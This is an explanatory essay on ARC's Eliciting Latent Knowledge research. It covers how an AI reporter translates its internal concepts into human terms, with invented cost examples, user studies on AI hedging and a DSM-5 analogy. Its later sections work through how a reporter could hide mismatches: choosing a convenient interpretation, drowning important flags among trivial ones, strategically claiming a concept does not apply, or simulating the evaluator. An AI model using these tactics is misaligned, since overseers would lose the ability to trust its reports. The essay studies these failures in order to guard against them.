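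The question about the strawberry is harder to answer if the AI builds a whole plant with the right DNA and picks the fruit from it. The questioner then has to trace the fruit's history further back, which is feasible soon after the AI arrives. Fifty years later, that history might be very long, and people might regard manufactured plants as the normal kind.

Bob's case shows that people can ask about a cause without understanding it. Nobody can describe exactly how his brain stores the name of a capital, but "he learned it at school" still refers to whatever mechanism stores it.

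But this assumes that the usual explanation is roughly right, and the officer's explanation is wrong. "They fell ill in the usual way, from bad air" is true about what usually happens in such houses but false about the air. If the officer thought to ask separate questions, each would still have a clear answer: nobody poisoned the children, the cause is the usual one, and it isn't the air.

The word "because" may also lack a good counterpart in the AI's model. One of the messy mismatches ARC worries about is an AI that reasons directly about a tangle of correlations without organising them into a structure people would recognise. Even if such an AI could predict the footage very well, it might be unclear which part of its model corresponds to "the reason it looks normal". Christiano and colleagues say they can't precisely specify what a correct translation should do, or even why one should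 exist. They can show that a training method fails on a clear case without such a specification, but someone who relied on the AI's answers would need one.

ARC would also let the AI attribute Bob's choice of a random number to chance, though it allows that "something beyond your understanding" may be a better answer. An AI that knows about the machines in Bob's brain doesn't believe the choice was chance, and most listeners would take the word literally. An answer can therefore meet narrow elicitation's standard for safety and still mislead the listener about things the standard doesn't cover.

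### Why plain questions might be enough

Christiano once expected missing concepts to be a severe problem for safety. In his example, an AI's plan involves tiny machines that people have no concept of. The correspondence map leaves the machines out, so in human terms people seem to be in control, even though the machines could easily overpower them or are already steering what they think.

He changed his mind, though not with much confidence. To cause the kind of harm people care about, the machines must eventually affect something that people have concepts for. Suppose they slightly bias brain events that people regard as random, so that years later people choose to make more paperclips. Even without a word for the machines, people can understand that these events are supposed to be random and consistently favour paperclips. An AI that planned this, or that could prevent it, must have worked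 out at least that much. If the AI is looking only a few weeks ahead and the harm would take decades, it must be relying on more abstract reasoning about the long term, and people should try to get honest answers based on that reasoning.

The argument in the 2021 report builds on this. Keeping people safe is like keeping the diamond safe, and in a world that is going well, nobody has to wonder whether people are alive, healthy and happy. If that becomes unclear, something has already gone wrong. People can therefore reject any plan that makes it unclear, without a definition of "alive" that covers every possible arrangement of atoms.

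That leaves questions nobody can answer yet, such as whether some alien form of life matters morally. ARC would defer these to people's future selves. A person today would judge only the next day or so, and might prefer a tomorrow in which they have eaten to one in which they missed a meal. The future self they choose then makes the next choice, and so on. Over many such steps, people learn new concepts, including the AI's, and can eventually judge things they couldn't at the start. Meanwhile, the AI keeps them safe, gathers resources and keeps options open.

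Christiano and colleagues say this requires that it be fairly easy to keep people safe while the AI does everything else, and that people be content for AI to postpone most large decisions. The AI and the people must also be capable of basic reasoning about the situation. Finally, the AI must match any rivals seeking power, or its side may have little influence left when the future selves decide.

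### Whether the plain words stay plain

Commenters on *ARC's first technical report* (2021), the post that announced the work, doubted that these questions are so clear. Charlie Steiner argued that whether something is "the same diamond" depends partly on how people think about diamonds, and not just on the object itself. As with imperfect counterparts, the danger is that a search for plans with good answers will find the situations where such details matter.

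ARC's remark that good futures contain few borderline cases doesn't fully answer this, because the search itself may produce them. A better reply is to treat "unclear" as "no". In terms of Field's rule for words with several candidate meanings, a plan passes only if "people are safe" is true on every candidate. Finding a borderline case then gives no advantage, provided the reporter recognises it as one. This test again requires a list of candidate meanings, and nobody knows how to draw one up for a large network.

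Ramana Kumar, another commenter, doubted that a question could be unambiguous if no possible observation would let people answer it. ARC replied that one can imagine simple worlds in which we know exactly what causes people's beliefs about diamonds, and that this cause could be absent without anyone being able to find out. ARC admitted that it had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but it saw little need for one while every existing method failed on clear cases. That is a good reason to postpone the definition during research, but it offers less reassurance to someone deciding whether to trust a finished system.

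Some of the words the safety argument relies on have already become unclear in ordinary life. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors began to use mechanical ventilators, and some patients' hearts kept beating after their brains had permanently stopped working. It was unclear whether these patients were alive. A rule that rejected every plan with an unclear answer would have rejected the ventilator, even though it worked properly and was saving many other people. The question could not wait for wiser generations, because families had to decide whether to continue treatment and surgeons needed organs for transplants. Doctors could still answer plainer questions, such as whether a patient would ever wake up, and those answers helped a great deal. But people also had to agree on where to draw the line between life and death.

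Whether people are "in control" depends on what would happen if they tried to do something, and questions about the past can't settle that. Christiano and colleagues say they won't ask the AI about tiny machines that fill a person's neurons and *could* influence them but are currently doing very little. Everything that has happened so far has its normal explanation, so the AI would have nothing to report. People could ask, "If we try to switch this system off next month, will it stay off?" That question is clear enough, but they would need a similar one for every power they want to keep.

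The concept of "the same person" matters most, because the plan depends on future selves. Mark Xu of ARC imagined someone replacing a person with a copy that makes subtly different moral judgements, for reasons nobody understands. No test that people already trust would reveal the swap. Narrow elicitation should still catch it, because "someone replaced her" is a very different history from "she went on living as usual", but it wouldn't catch a slow change that looks like noise in her brain.

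Small errors could also build up without any interference. ARC compares the sequence of future selves to a bucket brigade, in which each person passes the bucket to the next. If one day in 10,000 introduced a lasting error, about two-thirds of people would have at least one after thirty years. Christiano and colleagues reply, correctly, that people already run this risk in ordinary life. But in a life without AI, no powerful search system is looking for the days when a person is easiest to mislead.

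### Knowing when to stop

One response to ARC's request for feedback tried to show that a reporter can't stay within clear cases without information about what people value. Suppose a training method always produces a reporter that never wrongly answers "yes" and correctly answers "yes" in at least one case people couldn't judge themselves. Developers can add those new answers to the training data, train another reporter, and repeat. If this can always continue, the reporters together will eventually answer every case correctly, including those where people would have to decide what they want a word to mean. If the process has to stop before then, something must determine where it stops. Either way, the response argued, the process would need information about human values, but its data contained only plain facts.

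The response's example was surgery that turns a dog into its mirror image. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth mostly uses only one of the two. The mirror-image dog's organs would be good, but there would be no food it could live on. Mirroring a diamond would make no difference to its owner. According to the response, a reporter must know what people want from dogs and diamonds to recognize that "healthy" has been stretched too far and "in the vault" hasn't.

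Readers had good replies. One pointed out that the reporter can answer "ambiguous", and the AI can then look for a plan under which the diamond is clearly safe. Another noted that the argument is supposed to cover only questions with objective answers. Its conclusion about unclear cases follows only if those cases were included at the start, and a narrow method would have left them out. A third thought the process might stop once it had covered the cases that follow fairly directly from the examples. The response's writers acknowledged that they had no formal proof of impossibility.

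The dog example is still a problem, because the owner may not realise that "Is the dog healthy?" is unclear. The owner has never heard of left-handed molecules and will take "yes" at face value. "Will the dog be alive in a month?" gets a clear "no", as Christiano would predict, but only if the owner asks. A standard list of questions about long-term effects would help, though it would have to be long.

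### Arguments that change people's minds

Leaving hard questions to future selves works only if those selves reach their conclusions in an acceptable way. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a skillfully chosen ten-second advertisement. Five years after seeing it, you decide to devote your life to paperclips. No step along the way looks wrong to you, so narrow questions don't reveal the manipulation.

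ARC proposes comparing possible futures. Beforehand, you wouldn't have cared which of 1,000 advertisements you saw. If 999 of them lead to a version of you that finds paperclips dull, the AI should distrust the one that doesn't. The AI doesn't need to explain how that advertisement worked, but it must predict what would have happened if you had seen the others, and ARC isn't sure that an AI could be asked to do so.

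In the comments, Wei Dai asked why this wouldn't also filter out a friend's good argument. Christiano agreed that it would, unless you had specifically wanted to hear such arguments, because the method filters out anything that greatly changes your values without your having asked for it. He said that if you can't tell whether your friend is helping or manipulating you, the report won't help you decide. Dai was satisfied once it was clear that ARC wasn't trying to solve that problem. But future selves are supposed to become wiser partly by hearing arguments they didn't know to ask for, so protecting them from persuasion could also slow their learning.

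ARC's example of an altered atmosphere shows that the outcome in most possible futures can also be the wrong standard. If people stay sane only in the air they evolved to breathe, most other mixtures might slowly drive them mad. Under a simple comparison of futures, madness would then count as normal. ARC would give extra weight to futures that resemble the conditions people are adapted to. That is sensible, but someone has to judge which resemblances matter.

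### ARC's position in 2026

Michael Winer, speaking only for himself in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), still favours an AI that keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. He says the AI must be rewarded for making the world better, not for changing how the user will judge it, which he considers a real technical problem. He calls this part of the agenda ARC's most neglected and expects it to be years before anyone can test methods for it.

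Detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons is close to asking why footage looks normal. The search for ways to detect such outputs is mostly on hold. Winer reports that nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture.

Christiano has since returned to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes its main project as finding explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour. He still thinks such explanations would help developers define goals in terms of the causes of what people observe, but ARC has done little work recently on defining goals this way because he expects finding the explanations to be harder. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Neither he nor Winer withdraws the 2021 argument or explains how to keep the meaning of "safe" or "the same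 person" clear while an AI searches for exceptions.

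## What each policy does for the person who must decide

The health officer needs a reply that leads to the right repairs. We can therefore compare the four policies by applying each to the same houses and adding up the cost of the officer's decisions. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose 1,000 houses in a town have illness. The cause is an airborne infection in 900, a waterborne infection in 80, and deliberate poisoning in 20. Airing a house costs 1 unit and cures only the airborne cases. Investigating a house costs 3 and always finds and removes the cause. Untreated illness costs 10. The officer asks the AI whether each house has miasma, airs the house if the answer is "yes", and investigates if it is "no".

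### Adding up the decisions

An AI that answers with the nearest counterpart says "yes" for any infection and "no" for a poisoning, as Christiano and colleagues would want. The officer airs 980 houses. The airborne cases cost 1 each. The waterborne cases cost 11 each, which is 1 for a useless airing and 10 for the illness. The poisonings cost 3 each. The total is

900 × 1 + 80 × 11 + 20 × 3 = 1,840.

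Now suppose the AI flags the mismatch in the 80 waterborne houses, and the officer heeds a fraction r of these flags by investigating instead of airing. Each heeded flag reduces the cost from 11 to 3, so the total is 1,840 − 640r. If the officer heeds every flag, the total is 1,200, the lowest that any mix of airing and investigating can achieve.

If the AI attaches the same flag to all 980 "yes" answers, the officer still saves 640r in the waterborne houses. But in the airborne houses, heeding the flag means spending 3 instead of 1, which adds 1,800r. The town's total cost is therefore 1,840 + 1,160r, which rises the more the officer heeds the flag.

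Under the no-referent policy, the AI gives the same answer for every house. If the answer prompts the officer to investigate, the total is 3,000. If the officer takes it as an all-clear, nobody treats anything and the total is 10,000.

Under narrow elicitation, the officer asks a plainer question, such as "If I air this house, will they recover?" The AI says "yes" for 900 houses and "no" for 100, and the total is again 1,200. But the officer has to think of asking. If the officer asks about only a fraction q of the houses and relies on the AI's plain answer about miasma for the rest, the total is 1,840 − 640q.

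| Policy | Airborne (900) | Waterborne (80) | Poisoning (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterpart | 900 | 880 | 60 | 1,840 |
| Flag on waterborne cases, always heeded | 900 | 240 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Same flag on every "yes", always heeded | 2,700 | 240 | 60 | 3,000 |
| "No such thing", officer investigates | 2,700 | 240 | 60 | 3,000 |
| "No such thing", heard as an all-clear | 9,000 | 800 | 200 | 10,000 |
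| Plain question about recovery, always asked | 900 | 240 | 60 | 1,200 |

### What the ranking depends on

The plain "yes" does fairly well here because it is usually good enough. Let m be the fraction of "yes" cases in which the concept and its counterpart differ in a way that matters to the officer. Airing then costs 1 + 10m per house on average, and investigating costs 3. Investigating every "yes" case is cheaper when

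3 < 1 + 10m, that is, when m > 0.2.

In this town m is 80/980, or about 8 per cent, well below the break-even point of 20 per cent. If an AI knew only that its counterpart failed in 8 per cent of cases, and not which ones, it would do better not to mention the failures.

That conclusion depends on how large a loss we assign to an untreated illness. If the loss is 100, because children die of it, the break-even point falls to 2 per cent. The loss from the plain answer is then 9,040, while the loss from investigating every house stays at 3,000. Even so, replying "there is no such thing" would be risky, because it would lead to a greater loss than the plain answer if the officer took it as an all-clear in more than about 6 per cent of houses.

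The example also assumes that the reporter has nothing to gain from hiding a mismatch and that investigating always works. If one investigation in ten fails, the original break-even point rises from 20 to 30 per cent.

The most important assumption may be that a flag or a no-referent answer only prompts the officer to investigate. An AI that knows the cause can state it. If it says "There is no such thing as miasma, but the infection is in the air, so open the windows", the officer would spend 1 on an airborne case, just as with a plain "yes". Naming the cause would cut the no-referent total from 3,000 to 1,200 or less. Most of the difference between the policies in the table therefore comes from how much they tell the officer about the house, rather than from what they imply about the word "miasma".

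A defender of the no-referent answer could also object that the example stops too soon. Suppose the officer learns about germs from investigating the first 1,000 houses, then asks better questions and spends only 1,200 on each later thousand. Learning this way costs 1,160 more than plain answers would have, but it saves 640 on each later thousand, so the officer recovers the extra cost after about 1,800 more houses. This is a good argument for an officer who will be in the job for years, but a poor one for a family with a single sick child.

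### How people respond to an AI's doubts

The value of a flag depends heavily on r, and several experiments give a rough idea of how large r might be. Most of them test doubts about whether an answer is correct, which differ somewhat from doubts about whether a concept fits.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For two groups, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the AI's answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...").

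People who saw no hedges answered 63.9 per cent of the questions correctly. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8 per cent, and impersonal hedges to 67.9 per cent, though the second gain is small enough to be chance. People who never saw the AI scored 74.2 per cent, so the hedges mostly restored accuracy that the AI had reduced.

When the AI was wrong, people in the group without hedges followed it about 67 per cent of the time, and people who saw a first-person hedge on the wrong answer still followed it 48 per cent of the time. By that comparison, the hedge kept a little over a quarter of the people whom a plain answer would have misled from following it (r = 0.28). That would reduce the town's total only from 1,840 to about 1,660. People who saw hedges on some answers were also more careful with the others, so comparing hedged and unhedged answers within that group gives an r of only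 about 0.15.

These hedges helped even though, like a standing notice, they did not indicate which answers were wrong. Judging by the break-even calculation, this was probably because half of the AI's answers were wrong, and at that rate almost any reason to check is worth having. The same hedges might well have done harm if the AI had been right 92 per cent of the time.

An answer's wording strongly affects how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested this in a simulated trivia task. People never relied on answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", but they relied on 52 per cent of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92 per cent of those that began "I'm quite sure it's". People probably followed hedged answers more often in the medical study because each hedge came with a detailed explanation and links.

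In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people answers from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A counterpart statement is longer than a bare "yes", so it might increase the officer's trust in the answer it was meant to qualify.

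The researchers also looked at cases where the model's wording happened to match its confidence, such as "I am not sure" when it gave its answer a low probability. People judged the model's reliability better in these cases, but their own answers were no more accurate. Most of them had no specialist knowledge and no better source. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments replaced the model's answer with another, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions. The officer in the example can always investigate, but an officer without that option could heed every flag and still not save anyone.

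More detailed warnings don't necessarily make people check more. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty scores, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word. Accuracy was between 62 and 66 per cent in all four groups, with no significant differences. Scores for each word made people agree with the AI more often, 73 per cent of the time instead of 67. Scores for each step made people search the web less often, on about 25 per cent of questions instead of 34. The researchers suggest that people who saw the steps felt able to judge the answer without outside sources. That feeling may have been misplaced, because models often give confident scores to wrong answers.

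People may get better at interpreting an AI's stated confidence with practice. In an experiment in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw an AI's guess about some moving dots and how confident it was, judged whether the guess was right, and immediately learned the answer. Over 50 rounds with an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55 to 87 per cent. When high confidence instead meant the AI was probably wrong, 44 per cent of participants failed to learn the pattern.

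This favours selective flags over plain answers, because the officer hears the same plain "yes" whether or not airing the house works, and so has no signal to learn from. An officer who ignored a flag, aired the house and found the children still ill might act on the next flag, but would learn more slowly than people who got feedback within seconds.

### Putting the flag on the right houses

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the miasma problem. It concerns uncertainty about which object a description refers to. In a puzzle game, a person who can see a target pattern tells an AI which pieces to place. The AI can see the pieces but not the pattern. If the person asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two, the AI may place the wrong one and report, without expressing doubt, that it has placed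 the pink spiral piece.

The researchers showed 210 people recordings of such games and asked whether they would accept the AI's move. Each person saw one version of the AI's messages.

| What people saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The description, plus a hedge on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
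| The description, plus a hedge wherever the AI itself was unsure | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

The precise description closely resembles a counterpart statement, which said which piece the AI had chosen and expressed no doubt. With that statement, people rejected more of the wrong moves and still accepted the right ones. The formula for flagging every "yes" assumed that officers would react to a flag the same way in every house. That is reasonable for a standing notice, but a statement of what the AI found gives the officer a way to tell the houses apart. The comparison calls for caution because people in the game knew exactly which piece they wanted, while the officer has a much vaguer idea of what miasma is supposed to be.

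Adding a hedge helped further when the researchers chose where to put it, but they knew which moves were wrong, and a real system doesn't. When they placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, the benefit mostly disappeared. On correct moves that this method flagged, acceptance fell from 87 to 49 per cent, although there were only 13 such moves.

Misplaced flags would be costly in the town too. If the AI flags a fraction h of the waterborne houses and, by mistake, a fraction f of the airborne ones, the total is

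1,840 − 640hr + 1,800fr.

The flags save money only if f is less than about 0.36h. Poelitz and colleagues found that a rule based on the models' own uncertainty would catch between 57 and 68 per cent of wrong moves and flag between 41 and 48 per cent of correct ones. Even the best combination of those figures, 68 and 41, would give a total of about 1,840 + 300r, which is worse than having no flags.

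The models' uncertainty was a poor guide to their errors, partly because of lookalikes. When the researchers added pieces that resembled the intended one, the error rate rose from 19 to 50 per cent, but the models' reported uncertainty barely increased. They often assigned high confidence to a lookalike. This is worrying for concepts because the nearest counterpart to a human concept is in effect the best lookalike in the AI's model.

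The miasma case may still be easier in one way, because the AI doesn't need to detect its own mistakes. To flag the right houses, it needs to know whether the infection is in the air or the water, which its model predicts well. The difficulty may instead be getting it to volunteer what it knows. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) gave language models questions that omitted their subject. Of the 471 answers the models attempted, only 27 first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context, and about half of the 471 were wrong.

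### From Asperger's disorder to autism spectrum disorder

Psychiatrists faced a choice of this kind in 2013, when the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5, the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual. The previous edition had separate diagnoses for autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder and PDD-NOS, a residual category for people who had some of the features but fitted neither. DSM-5 merged all three into one diagnosis, autism spectrum disorder. According to *Subtyping the Autism Spectrum Disorder*, the manual merged Asperger's with autism because clinicians could not reliably distinguish the two in people of average or higher intelligence.

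Many people already had the old diagnoses, and their schools, insurers and state agencies used them to decide who got help. An insurer could easily have taken "Asperger's disorder no longer exists" to mean "this person no longer needs anything". So the manual included a rule, reproduced in Indiana University's *Diagnostic Criteria for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, that people with a "well-established" diagnosis of any of the three conditions "should be given" the new one. This amounts to answering with the nearest counterpart, with the manual specifying which counterpart to use. The manual also has clinicians record whether a person has an intellectual or language impairment. This works rather like a flag, because it keeps some of the distinctions that the merger removed.

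Without that rule, the new criteria would have excluded some of these people, but studies disagree widely about how many. *Heterogeneity thwarts autism explanatory power* quotes a review by Kulage and colleagues in which more than half the studies found that the new criteria reduced autism diagnoses by 25 to 68 per cent. One study described in *Subtyping the Autism Spectrum Disorder* found that 92 per cent of people with Asperger's would keep a diagnosis, while other studies found some of the largest losses in this group. *The Diagnosis of Autism* points out that some of the early, alarming results came from draft criteria that differed from the published ones.

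Whether children met the new criteria depended heavily on their old diagnosis. In a sample of children at clinics, *Design and Cohort Characteristics of the Social Spectrum Study* found that 56 of 61 with autistic disorder met the new criteria, as did 4 of 5 with Asperger's, but only 5 of 32 with PDD-NOS. Five children are too few to say much about Asperger's. The PDD-NOS figures suggest that a single carry-over rule covered both children with autistic disorder, who mostly fitted the new concept, and children with PDD-NOS, who mostly didn't.

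By the break-even reasoning, a mismatch that common would justify re-examining everyone with PDD-NOS, but this would help only if it led to something better than what they already had. DSM-5 introduced a diagnosis, social communication disorder, for people with social difficulties but no repetitive behaviour. If their school or insurer didn't pay for help with that condition, the more accurate label would have left them worse off.

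The largest comparison comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years* (Baio, Wiggins and colleagues, 2018) applied both definitions to most of the records from an 11-state survey. The old definition counted less than 5 per cent more children than the new one. The carry-over rule explains part of this close agreement, since a child could meet the new definition simply by having an earlier diagnosis. Children with no earlier diagnosis or autism classification at school were 47 per cent less likely to meet the new definition than the old one.

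The effect on services is harder to measure. Before the change, some experts and advocacy groups feared that people would lose their diagnosis and the help that came with it, though The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reported that most studies up to then suggested otherwise. *Autism in DSM-5* warned of large effects on eligibility if the early studies proved right. Kulage and colleagues wrote that people had fallen outside the thresholds for state, school and insurance services, but that claim concerns eligibility under the criteria, not how many people lost help. Some people probably benefited from the change. The old manual did not allow autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder to be diagnosed together, and *Machine Learning Differentiation of Autism Spectrum Sub-Classifications* suggests that allowing both diagnoses may have improved treatment for people who have both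 conditions.

The rule protected people who already had a diagnosis, but not those assessed later. Of two children with the same social difficulties and no repetitive behaviour, the one diagnosed with PDD-NOS in 2012 would keep an autism diagnosis and whatever help came with it, while the one assessed in 2014 might get neither.

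## How each policy can hide a mismatch

So far, the reporter has had nothing to gain from hiding a mismatch. Now suppose the landlord supplies the AI, and the officer orders expensive repairs wherever the AI reports miasma. The landlord wants the AI to answer "no" as often as possible, preferably without an outright lie.

### Choosing the map to suit the answer

If the AI answers with the nearest counterpart, the landlord may not need a lie. A correspondence map based on smell gives "no" for a house with a fresh yard and a contaminated well, and a map based on illness gives "no" for a house with a stinking yard and a clean well. A reporter that can choose a new map for each house can therefore clear both. Each answer is honest under some map, but the officer never sees which map was used.

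Training can have the same effect without a dishonest landlord. Developers reward the reporter for answers they approve of, so training favours any map that makes those answers true. Logicians call such a map an *interpretation*, an assignment of meanings to words under which a given set of sentences is true. Interpretations are very easy to find. Suppose the developers have approved answers for 20 houses in a town of 100, and each house puts the AI into a slightly different internal state. If "miasma" means being in one of the states where the approved answer was "yes", all 20 answers are true. The definition can also include or exclude the state for each of the other 80 houses without affecting those answers, so 2⁸⁰ interpretations, or about a million billion billion, fit them equally well.

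Developers can penalise complicated interpretations, which rules out most of these. But if people approved some wrong answers, an interpretation that makes those answers true will fit better than the intended one. Gödel's completeness theorem, which proves that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, suggests that a reporter could go further. It could predict what the officer would believe and then, if the AI's model has enough distinct states, build an interpretation that makes the belief true. The reporter would translate faithfully under that interpretation but give the same answers as a human simulator.

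A mismatch is less likely to stay hidden in translation between two human languages, because speakers of either language can object to a bad translation. When the translation is from a network's world model into human concepts, nobody can catch such errors unless developers find a separate way to test it.

### How much an unrestricted map can fit

One way to test whether a pattern of activity in the network stands for "contaminated well" is to swap in the pattern from a house with clean water. If it does, the AI's predictions about illness should change. Researchers use such tests to decide whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that even this demanding test proves nothing if the map between the network and the algorithm can take any form.

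Their map is a reversible function that turns the activity in a layer into a new set of variables, some of which stand for steps in the algorithm. The researchers run the network on one input, replace one of these variables with its value from another input, convert the variables back into layer activity, and let the network finish. They then count how often the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

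They prove that a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

1. It is possible to list the inputs, even if the list never ends.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
3. Every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

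Roughly, if each input produces distinct activity in a layer, a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. It can recover the input from that activity, compute what the algorithm would do, and write in whatever activity produces the right output.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because some of the networks could not do the task. In one experiment, language models had to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The answer is "Juana", and the proposed algorithm has a single intermediate step that records the order of the names. Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the most flexible maps reached 100 per cent accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. In a simpler task, comparing two pairs of items, a flexible map reached over 80 per cent on a random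 network.

Linear maps, which are much less flexible, were more informative. On the largest language model, their accuracy roughly followed the model's ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it had probably learned part of the task.

The flexible maps also had limits. One algorithm for the comparison task stayed at around 50 per cent with every map, apparently because the maps were too small. More importantly, maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with new names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new cases.

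So "nearest" constrains a reporter only if someone decides several things before seeing the answers. One is the form the map may take, which there is no principled way to choose. A strict limit can miss concepts that the network stores in a complicated way, while a loose one lets the map fit almost anything. The map should also pass a test on new kinds of house, as the result with the names suggests, and the reporter should then use it for every house and every question. Developers should also list the parts of the concept that every map must keep. If the map must keep "miasma sickens people", for example, the reporter can't say that the house with the contaminated well is free of miasma.

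If a concept is a natural latent, any model that fully explains the same observations must contain it, which would make its counterpart easier to choose. For other concepts, developers will have to pick a counterpart and publish it, as the psychiatrists did for Asperger's disorder, so that people can at least dispute the choice.

### Too many flags, or too few

An AI that has to flag mismatches can hide the important ones among many that don't matter. In the town with 980 infected houses, 80 had an infection in the water. If the AI flags only those 80, the officer knows that the water is at fault in any flagged house. If it flags all 980, the flags don't help the officer tell one infected house from another. If it flags the 80 and another 400, it has disclosed every mismatch, but only one flag in six matters, and the officer may soon stop reading them.

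Missing flags are harder to detect than false ones. The officer discovers a false flag by visiting the house and finding that the water is fine, but a missing flag prompts no visit. If the AI left out 8 of the 80 flags, inspectors choosing at random would have to test the water at about 280 of the 908 unflagged houses to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an omission. In this town, children who stayed ill after an airing would reveal the mismatch sooner. A mismatch whose effects take years to appear could go unnoticed for much longer.

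### "No such thing" as a way to avoid bad news

A no-referent answer may be true, or it may be a way to avoid giving a bad answer. A company's silence can be ambiguous in a similar way. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers theories of why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. In one of them, investors don't know whether a silent manager is hiding something or has no news.

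If investors knew the manager had news, silence wouldn't work. Smith explains this in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, people will assume a silent student has about 2.9. Everyone above 2.9 then does better by revealing their grades, which lowers the assumed grade of the rest to 2.45, and so on until nearly everybody has revealed theirs. Dye's model stops this process by adding people who have nothing to reveal and can't prove it.

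We can illustrate the model with an AI, though this isn't evidence that AI reporters behave this way. Suppose a clinic's AI proposes treatments for dogs, and owners ask how healthy each treatment would leave the dog. With probability *p* the word "healthy" applies, and the dog's health is a number *x*, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With probability 1 − *p* the word doesn't apply, as perhaps it didn't to the mirror-image dog. Owners assign those cases the average value, ½.

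The AI's goal is for owners to expect good results. Owners can check any number it gives, so it can't invent one, but they can't check a claim that "healthy" doesn't apply. The AI's best plan is to report *x* when *x* is at least some threshold *t*, and otherwise claim that the word doesn't apply.

An owner who hears that "healthy" doesn't apply could be in either of two situations. With probability 1 − *p* the claim is true, and the result is worth ½. With probability *pt* the AI is hiding a value between 0 and *t*, which is *t*/2 on average. The owner's estimate is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

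[(1 − *p*) × ½ + *pt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].

The AI hides any *x* below this estimate and reports any *x* above it, so the estimate must equal *t*. Setting them equal and multiplying out gives

*pt*²/2 + (1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*)/2 = 0.

For *p* = 0.5 the solution is *t* ≈ 0.41, and for *p* = 0.9 it is *t* ≈ 0.24.

| Chance that the concept applies (*p*) | Threshold (*t*) | Cases where the AI hides a value | No-referent answers that hide a value |
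|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

As *p* rises, the AI can hide only increasingly bad results, but more of its no-referent answers are false. If *p* is 0.99, the AI is hiding a result in nine out of ten of them. This suggests that developers should be most suspicious of a no-referent answer when the concept nearly always applies.

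Missing flags do worse in this model, because people have little reason to be suspicious when they weren't expecting a flag. Let *x* now measure how harmless a mismatch is. No flag normally means no mismatch, which is the best possible outcome, so the ½ in the owner's estimate becomes 1. If 8 per cent of cases have a mismatch, the threshold is about 0.96, and the AI flags only the mildest 4 per cent of mismatches.

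Narrow elicitation does much better. If people treat "unclear" as "no", a claim that the concept doesn't apply is worth 0 instead of ½. Then the only solution is *t* = 0, and the AI gains nothing by hiding a mismatch. However, people also reject some good plans to which the concept really doesn't apply. A mismatch can still go unnoticed if nobody asks the question that would reveal it. The result also depends on people being able to check the numbers the AI reports. When they can't, they have to rely on how developers trained the AI.

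### What feedback can and can't guarantee

Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to predict whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Suppose every label is right. The AI may have learned to judge whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would conclude, since either would fit the training labels perfectly. The two can give different answers after training, when the AI meets code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

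Their impossibility theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the evaluator's best guesses are right in every training situation but wrong in at least one situation outside training, and that the training method doesn't favour any of the AIs that answer optimally in training over the others. The method may then produce an AI that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly. In the proof, this AI gives the same answers as an honest one during training, so nothing rules it out, but it answers dishonestly when the evaluator is wrong.

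The theorem shows that the problem may occur, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. A training method that happened to favor honest AIs could avoid it. But training could also favor dishonest ones. Christiano and colleagues worry that a human simulator may be simpler than a direct translator.

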